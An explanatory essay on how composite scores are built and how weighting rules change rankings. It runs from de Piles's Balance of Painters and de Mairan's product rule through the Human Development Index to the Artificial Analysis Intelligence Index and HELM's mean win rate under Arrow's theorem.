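The same comparison also provides evidence about the weights. When Ginsburgh and Weyers replaced the four marks with their plain sum, they could predict the length almost as well, at 35 per cent. They concluded that each criterion has the same weight, despite de Piles's writings in defence of colour. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Each extra point was associated with about 4 more lines for composition, 7 for colour and expression, and 8 for drawing, but each of these estimates could easily be off by several lines. For colour, the plausible range is about 1 to 13. The data are compatible with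 equal weights, but also with colour counting twice as much as composition.

### Akenside's final estimate

The poet and physician Mark Akenside published a "Ballance of the Poets" in 1746 under the pen name Musiphron. He left out living poets because he knew they were vain. According to Spoerhase, Akenside thought that de Piles had used too few criteria and should have given each painter an overall score. Akenside marked poets out of twenty on eight criteria, including taste, versification, dramatic expression and "critical ordonnance" (the internal structure of a work).

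Akenside put a dash where a criterion did not suit a poet's kind of writing. Pindar, who wrote odes, has a dash for dramatic expression. De Piles had left two cells empty, Guido Reni's composition and Polidoro da Caravaggio's colour, apparently because he was unsure what to put. Adding up the marks treats both dashes and blanks as zeros. Suppose one poet has 15 on six criteria and dashes for the other two, and another has 12 on all eight. The second has the higher total, 96 to 90, but the first has the higher average on the criteria that apply, 15 to 12. Averaging is fairer to Pindar, but it lets a poet gain from a dash on a criterion where he would have done badly.

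Akenside avoided the problem by giving each poet a "Final Estimate", a separate mark that was neither the sum nor the average of the others. Homer and Shakespeare got 18, Milton 17 and Virgil 16. He printed these four names in italics as a standard for judging the rest, so a reader unsure what a 12 meant could at least compare it with Virgil's 16.

Shakespeare's final estimate of 18 could not have been an ordinary average of his marks. He has a zero for critical ordonnance, so even a perfect 20 on each of the other seven criteria would give him an average of 17.5. Lucretius has a zero for morality and still has a final estimate of 10. Akenside could decide that a fault mattered little in one poet and a great deal in another, which no fixed set of weights allows. But nobody can check the result. A reader who thinks Shakespeare deserves a 15 cannot find the step at which Akenside went wrong,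 and Akenside may not have used the eight marks at all to reach his estimate.

### De Mairan's product

In *Remarques sur la Balance des Peintres de M. de Piles*, the scientist Jean-Jacques d'Ortous de Mairan (1755) told the French Academy of Sciences that de Piles's main error was to judge painters by adding their marks instead of multiplying them. He argued that talents penetrate one another, as mass and speed do in a moving body, rather than lying side by side. A body with 4 units of mass and 3 of speed has 12 units of force, not 7, because each unit of mass moves with all three units of speed. In the same way, good composition uses all of a painter's drawing, colour and expression, and gains from them in turn.

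He also argued that great qualities rarely occur together. A painter who spends years on one has less time for the others, so someone who combines several deserves more than the sum of the credit for each.

Take two painters, one with 12 on every criterion and one with 18, 18, 10 and 2. Both sets of marks add up to 48. Their products are

$$12 \times 12 \times 12 \times 12 = 20{,}736 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 18 \times 18 \times 10 \times 2 = 6{,}480.$$

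Multiplying changes several places in de Piles's table:

| Painter | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Rubens | 65 | 67,626 |
| Raphael | 65 | 66,096 |
| Le Brun | 56 | 32,768 |
| Correggio | 53 | 30,420 |
| Poussin | 53 | 22,950 |
| Lanfranco | 42 | 9,100 |
| Veronese | 44 | 7,200 |

Poussin ties with Correggio on the sum but loses on the product because he scored only 6 for colour. Veronese falls behind Lanfranco on the product because he scored only 3 for expression.

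De Mairan also treated the sizes of the products as meaningful. He wrote that the ratio of Raphael's merit to Le Brun's, which had been 7 to 6, would now be about 2 to 1. The order of the products doesn't justify that ratio. Their fourth roots, which are the geometric means of the scores, put the painters in the same order but give Raphael 16.0 and Le Brun 13.5, a ratio close to 7 to 6 again. To claim that Raphael was twice the painter, de Mairan would have to show that the product itself measures merit, and the comparison with moving bodies doesn't show this.

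An English handbook of 1821, in its chapter on the *Balance of Painters*, told students to add up the marks. It called the choice between sum and product a "nicety" and said that what mattered was whether the marks were right. This is fair for Veronese and Lanfranco, since one more point for Veronese's expression would raise his product to 9,600 and put him back in front. But the choice of rule also affects which errors matter most. Under the product, a critic has to be most careful with the lowest marks, because that extra point for expression raises Veronese's product by a third, while an extra point for composition would raise it by only a fifteenth.

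### Why the zeros became threes

De Piles had given several painters a zero: Pietro Testa for colour, Palma Vecchio for expression, and Gianfrancesco Penni for both composition and expression. De Mairan saw that multiplying the scores gave each of them "zero of painting", which de Piles could not have meant. A painter with no skill at all in composition would produce nothing, so a zero had to be wrong for anyone good enough to be in the table.

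De Mairan's remedy was to replace every zero with a 3. De Piles had left 19 and 20 unused because nobody was that good, and de Mairan likewise left 1 and 2 unused because no painter worth including could be that bad. He gave 3 to those farthest from perfection. Where de Piles had left a blank, de Mairan wrote $x$, so Guido Reni's product is $1{,}404x$. Even with an 18 for composition, Reni would reach only 25,272, which is less than Le Brun's 32,768.

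The choice of 3 is arbitrary, and it affects the ranking. Penni's nonzero marks are 15 and 8, and Palma's are 5, 6 and 16. With 3 in place of each zero, Palma wins by 1,440 to 1,080. With 5, Penni wins by 3,000 to 2,400, because he had two zeros to replace. Replacing zeros is also unfair to Giuseppe Cesari, who had a 2 for expression when Caravaggio had a zero. If Caravaggio's zero becomes a 3 and Cesari keeps his 2, Caravaggio ranks above him for expression.

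### Weights that cancel

De Mairan thought another advantage of multiplying was that nobody needed to agree on the relative value of the criteria. If a degree of composition is worth two degrees of anything else, every painter's product doubles and the ranking stays the same. If the scores are added, doubling composition breaks the tie between Raphael and Rubens, putting Rubens ahead by 83 to 82.

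The arithmetic is right, but the weights still have to be chosen, because the powers in a product act as weights. Squaring composition increases Rubens's lead over Raphael from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent, while squaring drawing puts Raphael well ahead. De Mairan conceded in a footnote that powers would change the result, and said that anyone who wanted them could put them in.

So he still had to defend treating the four criteria as equals. Composition and expression might seem nobler because they need more intellect, but poets need them too, whereas drawing and colour together make someone a painter. He could not settle the matter, and concluded that the extreme difficulty of ranking the four "morally proves" that they are equal. The difficulty shows only that he had no better proposal, because someone who cannot tell whether drawing matters more than colour has no more evidence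 that they matter equally than that one matters slightly more.

### The same choice in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme made de Mairan's change in 2010. Its Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Anand notes in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018) that the index used to be the ordinary average of the three marks and is now their geometric mean, with equal weights in both.

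The change was supposed to end the fixed exchange rates of the old average. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion objected that it had also greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones. In the World Bank version of the paper, he describes a poor country whose health system collapses. Life expectancy falls, but a little economic growth is enough to raise the index.

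Suppose a poor country scores 0.6 for life expectancy and 0.3 for each of the other components, and its life expectancy score falls to 0.57. Under the old average, its income score would have to rise by 0.03 to make up for the loss. Under the geometric mean it has to rise by only 0.016, because income starts from a lower score. In money the amount is smaller still, because the index uses the logarithm of income, which a poor country can raise with a few dollars per person. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed these trade-offs between income and life expectancy.

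In the new index, the value of extra years of life also depends on a country's schooling and income. Suppose an imaginary rich country has the same 0.6 for life expectancy as the poor country, but 0.9 for schooling and income. If both raise life expectancy to 0.63, the old index goes up by 0.01 in each, while the new one goes up by 0.006 in the poor country and 0.013 in the rich one. De Mairan argued the same about painters, that each talent is worth more when combined with others. Good drawing plausibly does more for a painter who can also compose, but it is much harder to defend counting a longer life for less because the people living it are poor. Ravallion had the opposite complaint about schooling, which the new index values at many times its economic returns.

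The office that produces the index replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, part of an exchange on the website of New York University's Development Research Institute. It said that the index measures how much each component adds to people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and to be, and therefore "tells you nothing about the intrinsic value" of a longer life or a higher income. Extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country, so its contribution in a poor one looks huge by comparison. The office added that its critics had given no moral reason for rejecting these principles and had proposed no alternatives.

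The reply does correct one misreading, since an exchange rate between contributions to capabilities need not be a price on human life. But it does not answer Ravallion's example, in which the health system collapses and the index rises. The office would have to maintain that people's capabilities have grown overall, and the general principle that income matters more to the poor does not show that a small rise in income outweighs the lost years of life.

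A rejoinder on the same site, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), applied both formulas to the same data. The new formula lowered the figures of countries that were already low, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa. Some fall was inevitable, because a geometric mean is always below the ordinary average unless all the marks are equal. The lower figures therefore do not show that these countries had got worse, though a reader comparing an old report with a new one could easily think so.

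Ravallion proposed a different formula that still limits substitution. According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, the family of indices he drew on has more sensible exchange rates than the Human Development Index but ranks countries less sensibly. The article traces each fault to particular assumptions in the formulas and shows how to build an index without them.

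## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: weights set by its editors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its marks by the rule that de Mairan rejected. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted sum of results on nine benchmarks, and the company chooses the weights. In the current version, 5.0.1, four categories each have 25 per cent of the weight.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
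|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on a command line | 15% |
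| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions answered correctly | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not giving false answers as true | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% |

AA-Omniscience supplies two criteria, so each model's profile has ten marks.

Artificial Analysis justifies using a single number by calling the index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence." It says it is confident that no other existing metric is more useful for comparing models, but concedes that the index may not apply directly to every use.

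Anything outside the nine benchmarks has a weight of zero. The tests are mostly in English text, and the company reports visual reasoning, speech and multilingual ability separately. A model that got much worse at Swahili, one of sixteen languages in the separate Multilingual Index, would keep the same Intelligence Index score. Images have a small effect, because 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include an image. A model that cannot take images gets only the text of those questions, which can lower its Intelligence Index score by up to 2.7 points.

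### Reasons for the weights

Artificial Analysis (2026) moved weight towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, in version 4.1, announced in June. In September, for version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, so that developers could not game them. The weight of private tests rose from 20 per cent in version 4.1 to 40 per cent in version 4.2. It is now 60 per cent in version 5, where the private tests are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience.

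Both reasons help decide which tests should count for more, but neither explains why FrontierCode should count for 15 per cent instead of 12. Secrecy also makes a score easier to trust without making the skill more important. A hospital that wants answers about drug interactions does not need a model that codes well just because the coding questions are secret. The company does not apply this reason everywhere, since the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are public and still count for 15 per cent.

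Although the four categories count equally, the weight of each benchmark depends on how the company defines those categories. If it merged coding and science into one technical category and gave the three resulting categories a third each, the combined weight of the four coding and science benchmarks would fall from 50 per cent to 33.

### The leaders and their profiles

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest total, 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra follows with 62 and Gemini 4 Neon with 61. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on Terminal-Bench-Science and second to Fable 5.2 on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and factual accuracy. Its weak point is its hallucination rate of 59 per cent. Gemini 4 Neon scores 28 per cent on GDP.pdf and is rated 1700 on AA-Briefcase, according to Artificial Analysis'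 *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The index gives no weight to price or speed. Fable 5.2 scores four points higher than Neon, but it costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task in the index, while Neon costs $6.44 and takes about 21 minutes. A buyer has to decide separately whether the higher score is worth the higher price.

The company published more of the profiles in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 was then first and GPT-6 Astra second. Four of their marks, covering half the total weight, were:

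| Benchmark | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | +0.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | −0.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 72 | −1.1 |
| *Whole index* | *100%* | *58* | *57* | *about +1* |

On this half of the index, Opus was 0.7 points behind, so it must have gained about 1.7 points on the other half to finish one point ahead. These figures may be slightly off because GPT-6 Astra got its 72 on CritPt at a lower reasoning setting than the one used for its total. Opus led on three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models shared the lead on the remaining six.

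A model's total also depends on how long the user lets it reason. Opus scored 35 at its lowest reasoning setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. That difference is far larger than any gap between the leading models.

### What hallucination costs

AA-Omniscience contains 3,000 factual questions, and a model may decline to answer any of them. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model does not get right. It ranges from zero, for a model that declines all of those questions, to 100 per cent, for a model that answers all of them wrongly.

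Raising a model's hallucination rate from zero to 100 per cent lowers its index score by 5 points. The model could make up for this with 50 more points on HLE-Diamond or 33 more on FrontierCode. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent lowers its score by about 3 points. If it never hallucinated and its other marks stayed the same, it would score about 65, level with Fable 5.2.

The 5 per cent weight discourages guessing more than these figures suggest. Suppose a model answers 1,800 of 3,000 questions correctly and declines the other 1,200. If it guesses at one of those and is right, its accuracy rises by 1/3,000, which adds 0.0033 points to the index. If it is wrong, its hallucination rate rises by 1/1,200, which subtracts 0.0042 points. Guessing therefore raises the index on average only if the guess has at least a 56 per cent chance of being right. If the index counted accuracy alone, a guess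 with any chance of being right would raise it on average. A developer who wants a higher total therefore still has reason to train the model to decline questions it can't answer, even though a model that often fails to do so can come second.

Artificial Analysis penalises hallucination much more heavily in legal work. In Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal tasks that it reports outside the index, one material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This rule is probably closer to a law firm's priorities than a weight of 5 per cent.

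### Scaling as a hidden weight

AA-Briefcase does not produce a percentage. Judges, which are themselves AI models, compare two submissions for the same task, and the company combines these comparisons with the results of pass-or-fail checks into an Elo rating, the kind of rating used for chess players. It sets one older model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, to 1000 and converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

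$$x = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}.$$

Anything below 500 counts as 0 and anything above 2500 as 1. With a weight of 15 per cent, 100 Elo points add

$$15 \times \frac{100}{2000} = 0.75$$

points to the index. This is as much as a model gains from five more percentage points on FrontierCode. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their games.

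The 2000 in the formula affects the ranking as much as the 15 per cent does. If the company used a range of 1000 instead, 100 Elo points would add 1.5 points to the index, the same as if it had doubled the weight to 30 per cent. The company reserves the right to update these parameters as models improve, which could change how much AA-Briefcase counts without changing the table of weights.

For example, Neon's AA-Briefcase rating is 1700, while Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, a rating of 1609. That 91-point difference accounts for about 0.7 points of the index, and Neon's total is only one point higher than Carbon's. With a range of 4000, AA-Briefcase would have contributed half as much to that lead.

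The company fixes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, although the rating on its website can change later. For this reason, Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns readers not to reconstruct totals from the category profiles in his gallery of AI models. The difference can be tiny, as it is for Mistral Large 4. His marks for that model are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The total does not show that the model's mark for knowledge work is about three times its mark for science.

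Choosing harder questions can also widen the gaps between scores. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index uses only 40, because the company left out 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose that one of those seven solves 20 of the remaining problems and another solves 28. On all 70 problems they would score 71 and 83 per cent, a gap of 11 points. On the 40 they score 50 and 70 per cent, a gap of 20. At a weight of 10 per cent, the second model's lead adds 2 points to its index score instead of 1.1.

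For the same reason, two benchmarks with equal weights can contribute very differently to a gap between models. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 was 26 points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best models that anyone could download. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15 per cent. On FrontierCode, Claude scored 46 and DeepSeek 28, which accounted for 2.7 points of the gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, they scored 59 and 13, which accounted for 6.9.

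### Gates inside the sum

Each AutomationBench-AA task has objectives, which the model must achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. A model that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its mark is the share of objectives it achieves. FrontierCode similarly applies a list of checks to each attempt, some of them blocking, and an attempt that fails any blocking check gets zero.

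These gates stop a model from earning partial credit for a task that it completes in an unacceptable way. But the company then averages the zeros with the marks for other tasks. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks that together make up 5 per cent of the index, so breaking a guardrail in one of them lowers the index by at most 0.008 points. A model that broke a guardrail in all 657 could still score 95, while a gate on the whole index would give it zero.

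The average also doesn't show why a model lost points. Suppose one model breaks no guardrails and achieves 80 per cent of the objectives in every task, while a second achieves every objective but breaks a guardrail in a fifth of the tasks. Both score 80. Someone who checks the work afterwards might prefer the second model, but someone who lets it send emails and change customer records unsupervised should worry about it much more.

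In GDP.pdf and the two Terminal-Bench benchmarks, a model gets credit for a task only if it satisfies every criterion or passes every test, which amounts to taking the minimum of the results. The index is therefore fully compensatory between tasks but non-compensatory within many of them.

A gate on the whole index would need a threshold that the company could defend. If breaking a single guardrail disqualified a model, probably every model would score zero and the index could not rank them. A limit such as 1 per cent of tasks would avoid this, but a model just under the limit would keep its full total while one just over would score zero. For a general ranking, the company's choice not to gate the whole index is defensible. A buyer who cannot tolerate a particular kind of failure would have to look up its frequency separately.

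### From version 4.0 to version 5.0.1

Version 4.0 came out in January 2026 with ten benchmarks. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* lists four equally weighted categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general. The top score fell from 73 in the previous version to 50 because the new tests were harder. GPT-5.2 was first, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The weights have since changed as follows:

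| Benchmark | Version 4.1 (June) | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 20% | – |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 14% | – |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 8% | – |
| GPQA (science questions) | 6% | – |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | – |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, later HLE-Diamond | 12% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% |
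| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 5% |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% |
| FrontierCode | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 5% |

For version 4.1, Artificial Analysis upgraded three benchmarks and dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the best models. Claude Fable 5 kept its lead over the best model from any other company, which was nearly five points before the update and five points after it.

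The changes since June have been much larger. Five of the nine benchmarks in version 4.1 are gone, and the company has revised or replaced the questions in the other four. The two versions therefore share no unchanged benchmark, although they are less than five months apart. Some models now have totals from several versions:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
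| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | 52 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 53 | 50 |

*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, which Artificial Analysis published on 3 September 2026, gives the figures for version 4.1.1. On that version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Fable 5.1. In the announcement of version 4.3, Artificial Analysis put it six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

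Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced on 30 September that Google was "back as one of the top three labs". Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had tied with GPT-6 Astra and beaten GPT-6.1 Sol by a point. Four weeks later, version 5 of the index put Argon seven points behind GPT-6 Astra and five behind GPT-6.1 Sol. These reversals do not show the effect of the weights alone, since the company changed the tests at the same time.

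The gap between the leader and the best downloadable model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the downloadable models (although its developer had yet to release the weights), was furthest behind on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. This does not fit well with one possible explanation for the wider gap, that developers of open models had trained on public questions and the move to private tests exposed this.

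Even a change of grader can matter when a lead is small. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of the AI models that grade answers with a single newer one and updated the banking benchmark. Most totals moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, which is more than GPT-6.2 Astra's current one-point lead over Neon.

### When a small change in weights reverses a ranking

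Suppose one model scores 80, 70, 60 and 50 in four categories, and another scores 60, 60, 70 and 68. With equal weights, the first wins by 65 to 64.5. If two percentage points of weight move from the first category to the fourth, the weights become 23, 25, 25 and 27 per cent. The first model's total then falls to 64.4, the second's rises to 64.66, and the ranking reverses.

The first model leads by 20 points in the first category and trails by 18 in the fourth. Each percentage point of weight moved between them therefore costs it 0.38 points of its lead, and 1.3 percentage points are enough to produce a tie. In general, if one model leads another by $d_i$ on criterion $i$, moving an amount of weight $t$ from criterion $i$ to criterion $j$ changes its overall lead by

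$$t(d_j-d_i).$$

A lead is fragile when it is small and the two profiles are very different, unless one model dominates the other.

The same calculation works for real models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 4 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and 11 behind on CritPt. Moving about seven percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would have cancelled a one-point lead for Opus. That is a large change for a single benchmark, though Terminal-Bench's weight has fallen by six percentage points since June.

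Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is less sensitive to the weights. Moving five percentage points of weight from one benchmark to another would cancel it only if Fable's advantage were at least 60 points greater on the first than on the second. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, so a buyer who cared only about that kind of work would rank it first.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. They tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven domains, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure the work for which the best models are most valuable. Both their tasks and their priorities differ from those of the Intelligence Index,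 so comparing the two rankings doesn't isolate the effect of the weights either.

### The case for equal weights

Results from two psychologists suggest that weights often matter much less than this. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), the statistician and psychologist Howard Wainer argued that people predicting an outcome from several criteria can usually replace the best-fitting weights with equal ones and lose very little accuracy. Robyn Dawes came to a similar conclusion in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

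One of Dawes's examples involved predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's judgments correlated at only 0.19 with those ratings. A formula with weights estimated from data reached 0.38 when tested on new students, and one with equal weights reached 0.48. Estimated weights can do worse because they also fit chance patterns in their original sample that do not recur in the next group of students.

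The criteria must first have the same spread, and a higher mark on each must go with a better outcome. It also helps a great deal if the criteria are positively correlated. Suppose there are $n$ criteria with equal spread, and every pair has the same correlation $r$. The correlation between a total with weights $w_i$, which add up to 1, and an equally weighted total is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{r+(1-r)/n}{r+(1-r)(w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2)}}.$$

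When $r$ is high, the terms that contain the weights become small. A candidate who is good at one thing is then usually good at the others, so it matters little which one has the most weight.

| Correlation between any two criteria | Four criteria weighted 40, 30, 20 and 10% | The index's ten weights |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the ten marks in the Intelligence Index had equal spreads and correlations of 0.5, giving each a weight of 10 per cent would hardly change the ranking of a long list of models. Correlations this high are plausible for a list that runs from small, cheap models to the best ones, because the best tend to be better at almost everything. Non-hallucination may be an exception, since GPT-6.2 Astra has a high total but a rate of 59 per cent.

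Most readers care about the top of the list, where the argument is weakest. The leading models have similar totals, and if two models have the same total, one can be ahead on some criteria only by being behind on others. Among these models, the correlations between criteria may be near zero or negative, even if they are strongly positive across the whole list. The totals can then have a correlation of 0.99 over 74 models even though the top three change places.

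Dawes and Wainer also had an outcome to predict. The Oregon professors eventually rated the students, so those ratings could show which weights worked better. There is no such later rating for intelligence in general, and estimating the weights from the marks themselves, as the research group Epoch AI does for its own index, does not supply one. A company that had tried twenty models on its customers' requests could compare the share of requests each model resolved with the published marks. It might well find that equal weights predict that share as well as any others, but it would first have to choose criteria relevant to customer service.

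## HELM: averaging wins instead of scores

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a family of benchmarks that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in 2022. Artificial Analysis has to decide how many Elo points are worth one percentage point, but HELM at first avoided such decisions by counting only which model did better, not by how much.

They had good reason to, because HELM covers very different things. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the founding paper, has 16 core scenarios, each a type of task in a particular domain and language, such as summarising news articles. For each scenario, the team tried to measure accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to typos and rewording, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They managed to do this for 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and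 measure.

These marks have no common unit, and nobody knows how many points on one are worth a point on another. Efficiency can be a running time in seconds, while a toxicity mark comes from software that rates how offensive a text is. Even accuracy can mean the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test or, for a summary, a measure of how many words and phrases match a summary written in advance.

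### Mean win rate

The Stanford team ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate on a scenario is the share of the other models that it beats there, and its mean win rate is the average over all scenarios. If there are $m$ models and $N$ scenarios, and model $A$ beats $b_s(A)$ of the others on scenario $s$, then

$$W(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\frac{b_s(A)}{m-1}.$$

A model that comes first in every scenario gets 100 per cent, and one that comes last in every scenario gets zero. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) defended this rule for a smaller version of the benchmark with one accuracy measure per scenario. They called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically", whereas a win means the same thing whatever the units, and counting wins requires only that the marks rank the models.

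Counting wins requires all the models to take the same tests, which was unusual before HELM. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the average model had results on only 17.9 per cent of the core scenarios before it, and on 96 per cent afterwards.

As *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) notes, mean win rate is a Borda count. In this voting method, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it to the Academy of Sciences, where de Mairan had earlier argued for multiplying marks.

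The rule doesn't measure how badly a model fails. A model that comes last on a scenario gets zero for it, whether it scored half a point or fifty points below the next model.

### How a third model changes the winner

Suppose that models A and B have scores on five scenarios, and that a third model, C, then joins the leaderboard.

| Scenario | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 73 | 35 |
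| 3 | 70 | 68 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| *Average score* | *67.0* | *66.6* | *43.4* |
| *Mean win rate without C* | *60%* | *40%* | – |
| *Mean win rate with C* | *60%* | *70%* | *20%* |

Without C, A wins three of the five scenarios and leads by 60 to 40. When C joins, A stays at 60 per cent, because it beats both rivals in three scenarios and neither in the other two. B now beats both rivals in scenarios 4 and 5 and one of them in each of the others, so its mean win rate is

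$$\frac{1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac12}{5} = 70\%.$$

Adding C puts B ahead of A, even though neither model's scores have changed and C's average is more than 20 points below both of theirs. A third model can reverse the order like this only when there are at least five scenarios. With three scenarios, of which A wins two, C can at most bring B into a tie with A.

A developer could exploit this by submitting near-copies of its own model. If C were a version of B that scored one point lower on everything, it would rank the same as it does in the table, and B would again overtake A.

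Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found similar reversals in HELM's results for 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of exam questions. For high-school world history, for example, they ranked fifteen models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length of output, which gives the same order as mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all fifteen but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth.

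### Arrow's theorem

Mean win rate lacks a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A voting rule has this property if the final order of two candidates depends only on how each voter ranks those two. The strict definition concerns changes in the voters' rankings, not in the list of candidates, but mean win rate fails it too. If C's scores in scenarios 4 and 5 drop to 55 and 45, A now beats C in both. A's mean win rate rises to 80 per cent and passes B's, even though A and B keep their order in every scenario.

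In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have this property without giving up something else. His theorem covers rules that combine the rankings of at least two voters over at least three candidates. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, so if A is at least as high as B, and B as C, then A is at least as high as C.
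- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter ranks A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose preference for one candidate over another always prevails, whatever the others prefer.

On a leaderboard, the models correspond to candidates and the scenarios to voters, with each scenario's scores used to rank the models from highest to lowest. Any aggregation rule that uses only these rankings must break at least one of the conditions. Mean win rate breaks independence and satisfies the other four.

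Pairwise majority, which ranks A above B if A does better on more of the tests, satisfies independence but breaks social ordering. Gordienko and colleagues applied it to MMLU's formal logic questions, with three metrics as the tests. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. These results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with every majority.

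The theorem guarantees only that each rule fails for some combination of rankings. A particular benchmark may never produce such a combination, so its leaderboard may be stable. For example, if A beats B on every scenario, adding a third model cannot put B ahead on mean win rate.

### Why comparable scores escape

The average scores in the table are 67.0 for A and 66.6 for B, whatever C scores. Averaging also gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. This does not contradict Arrow, because his theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) explains that his conditions exclude any information about the size of a difference, such as whether two candidates are 0.0001 apart or 1000. An average depends on this information. If B had lost scenarios 1 to 3 by one point each instead of two, no scenario's ranking would change,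 but B's average would rise to 67.2, above A's.

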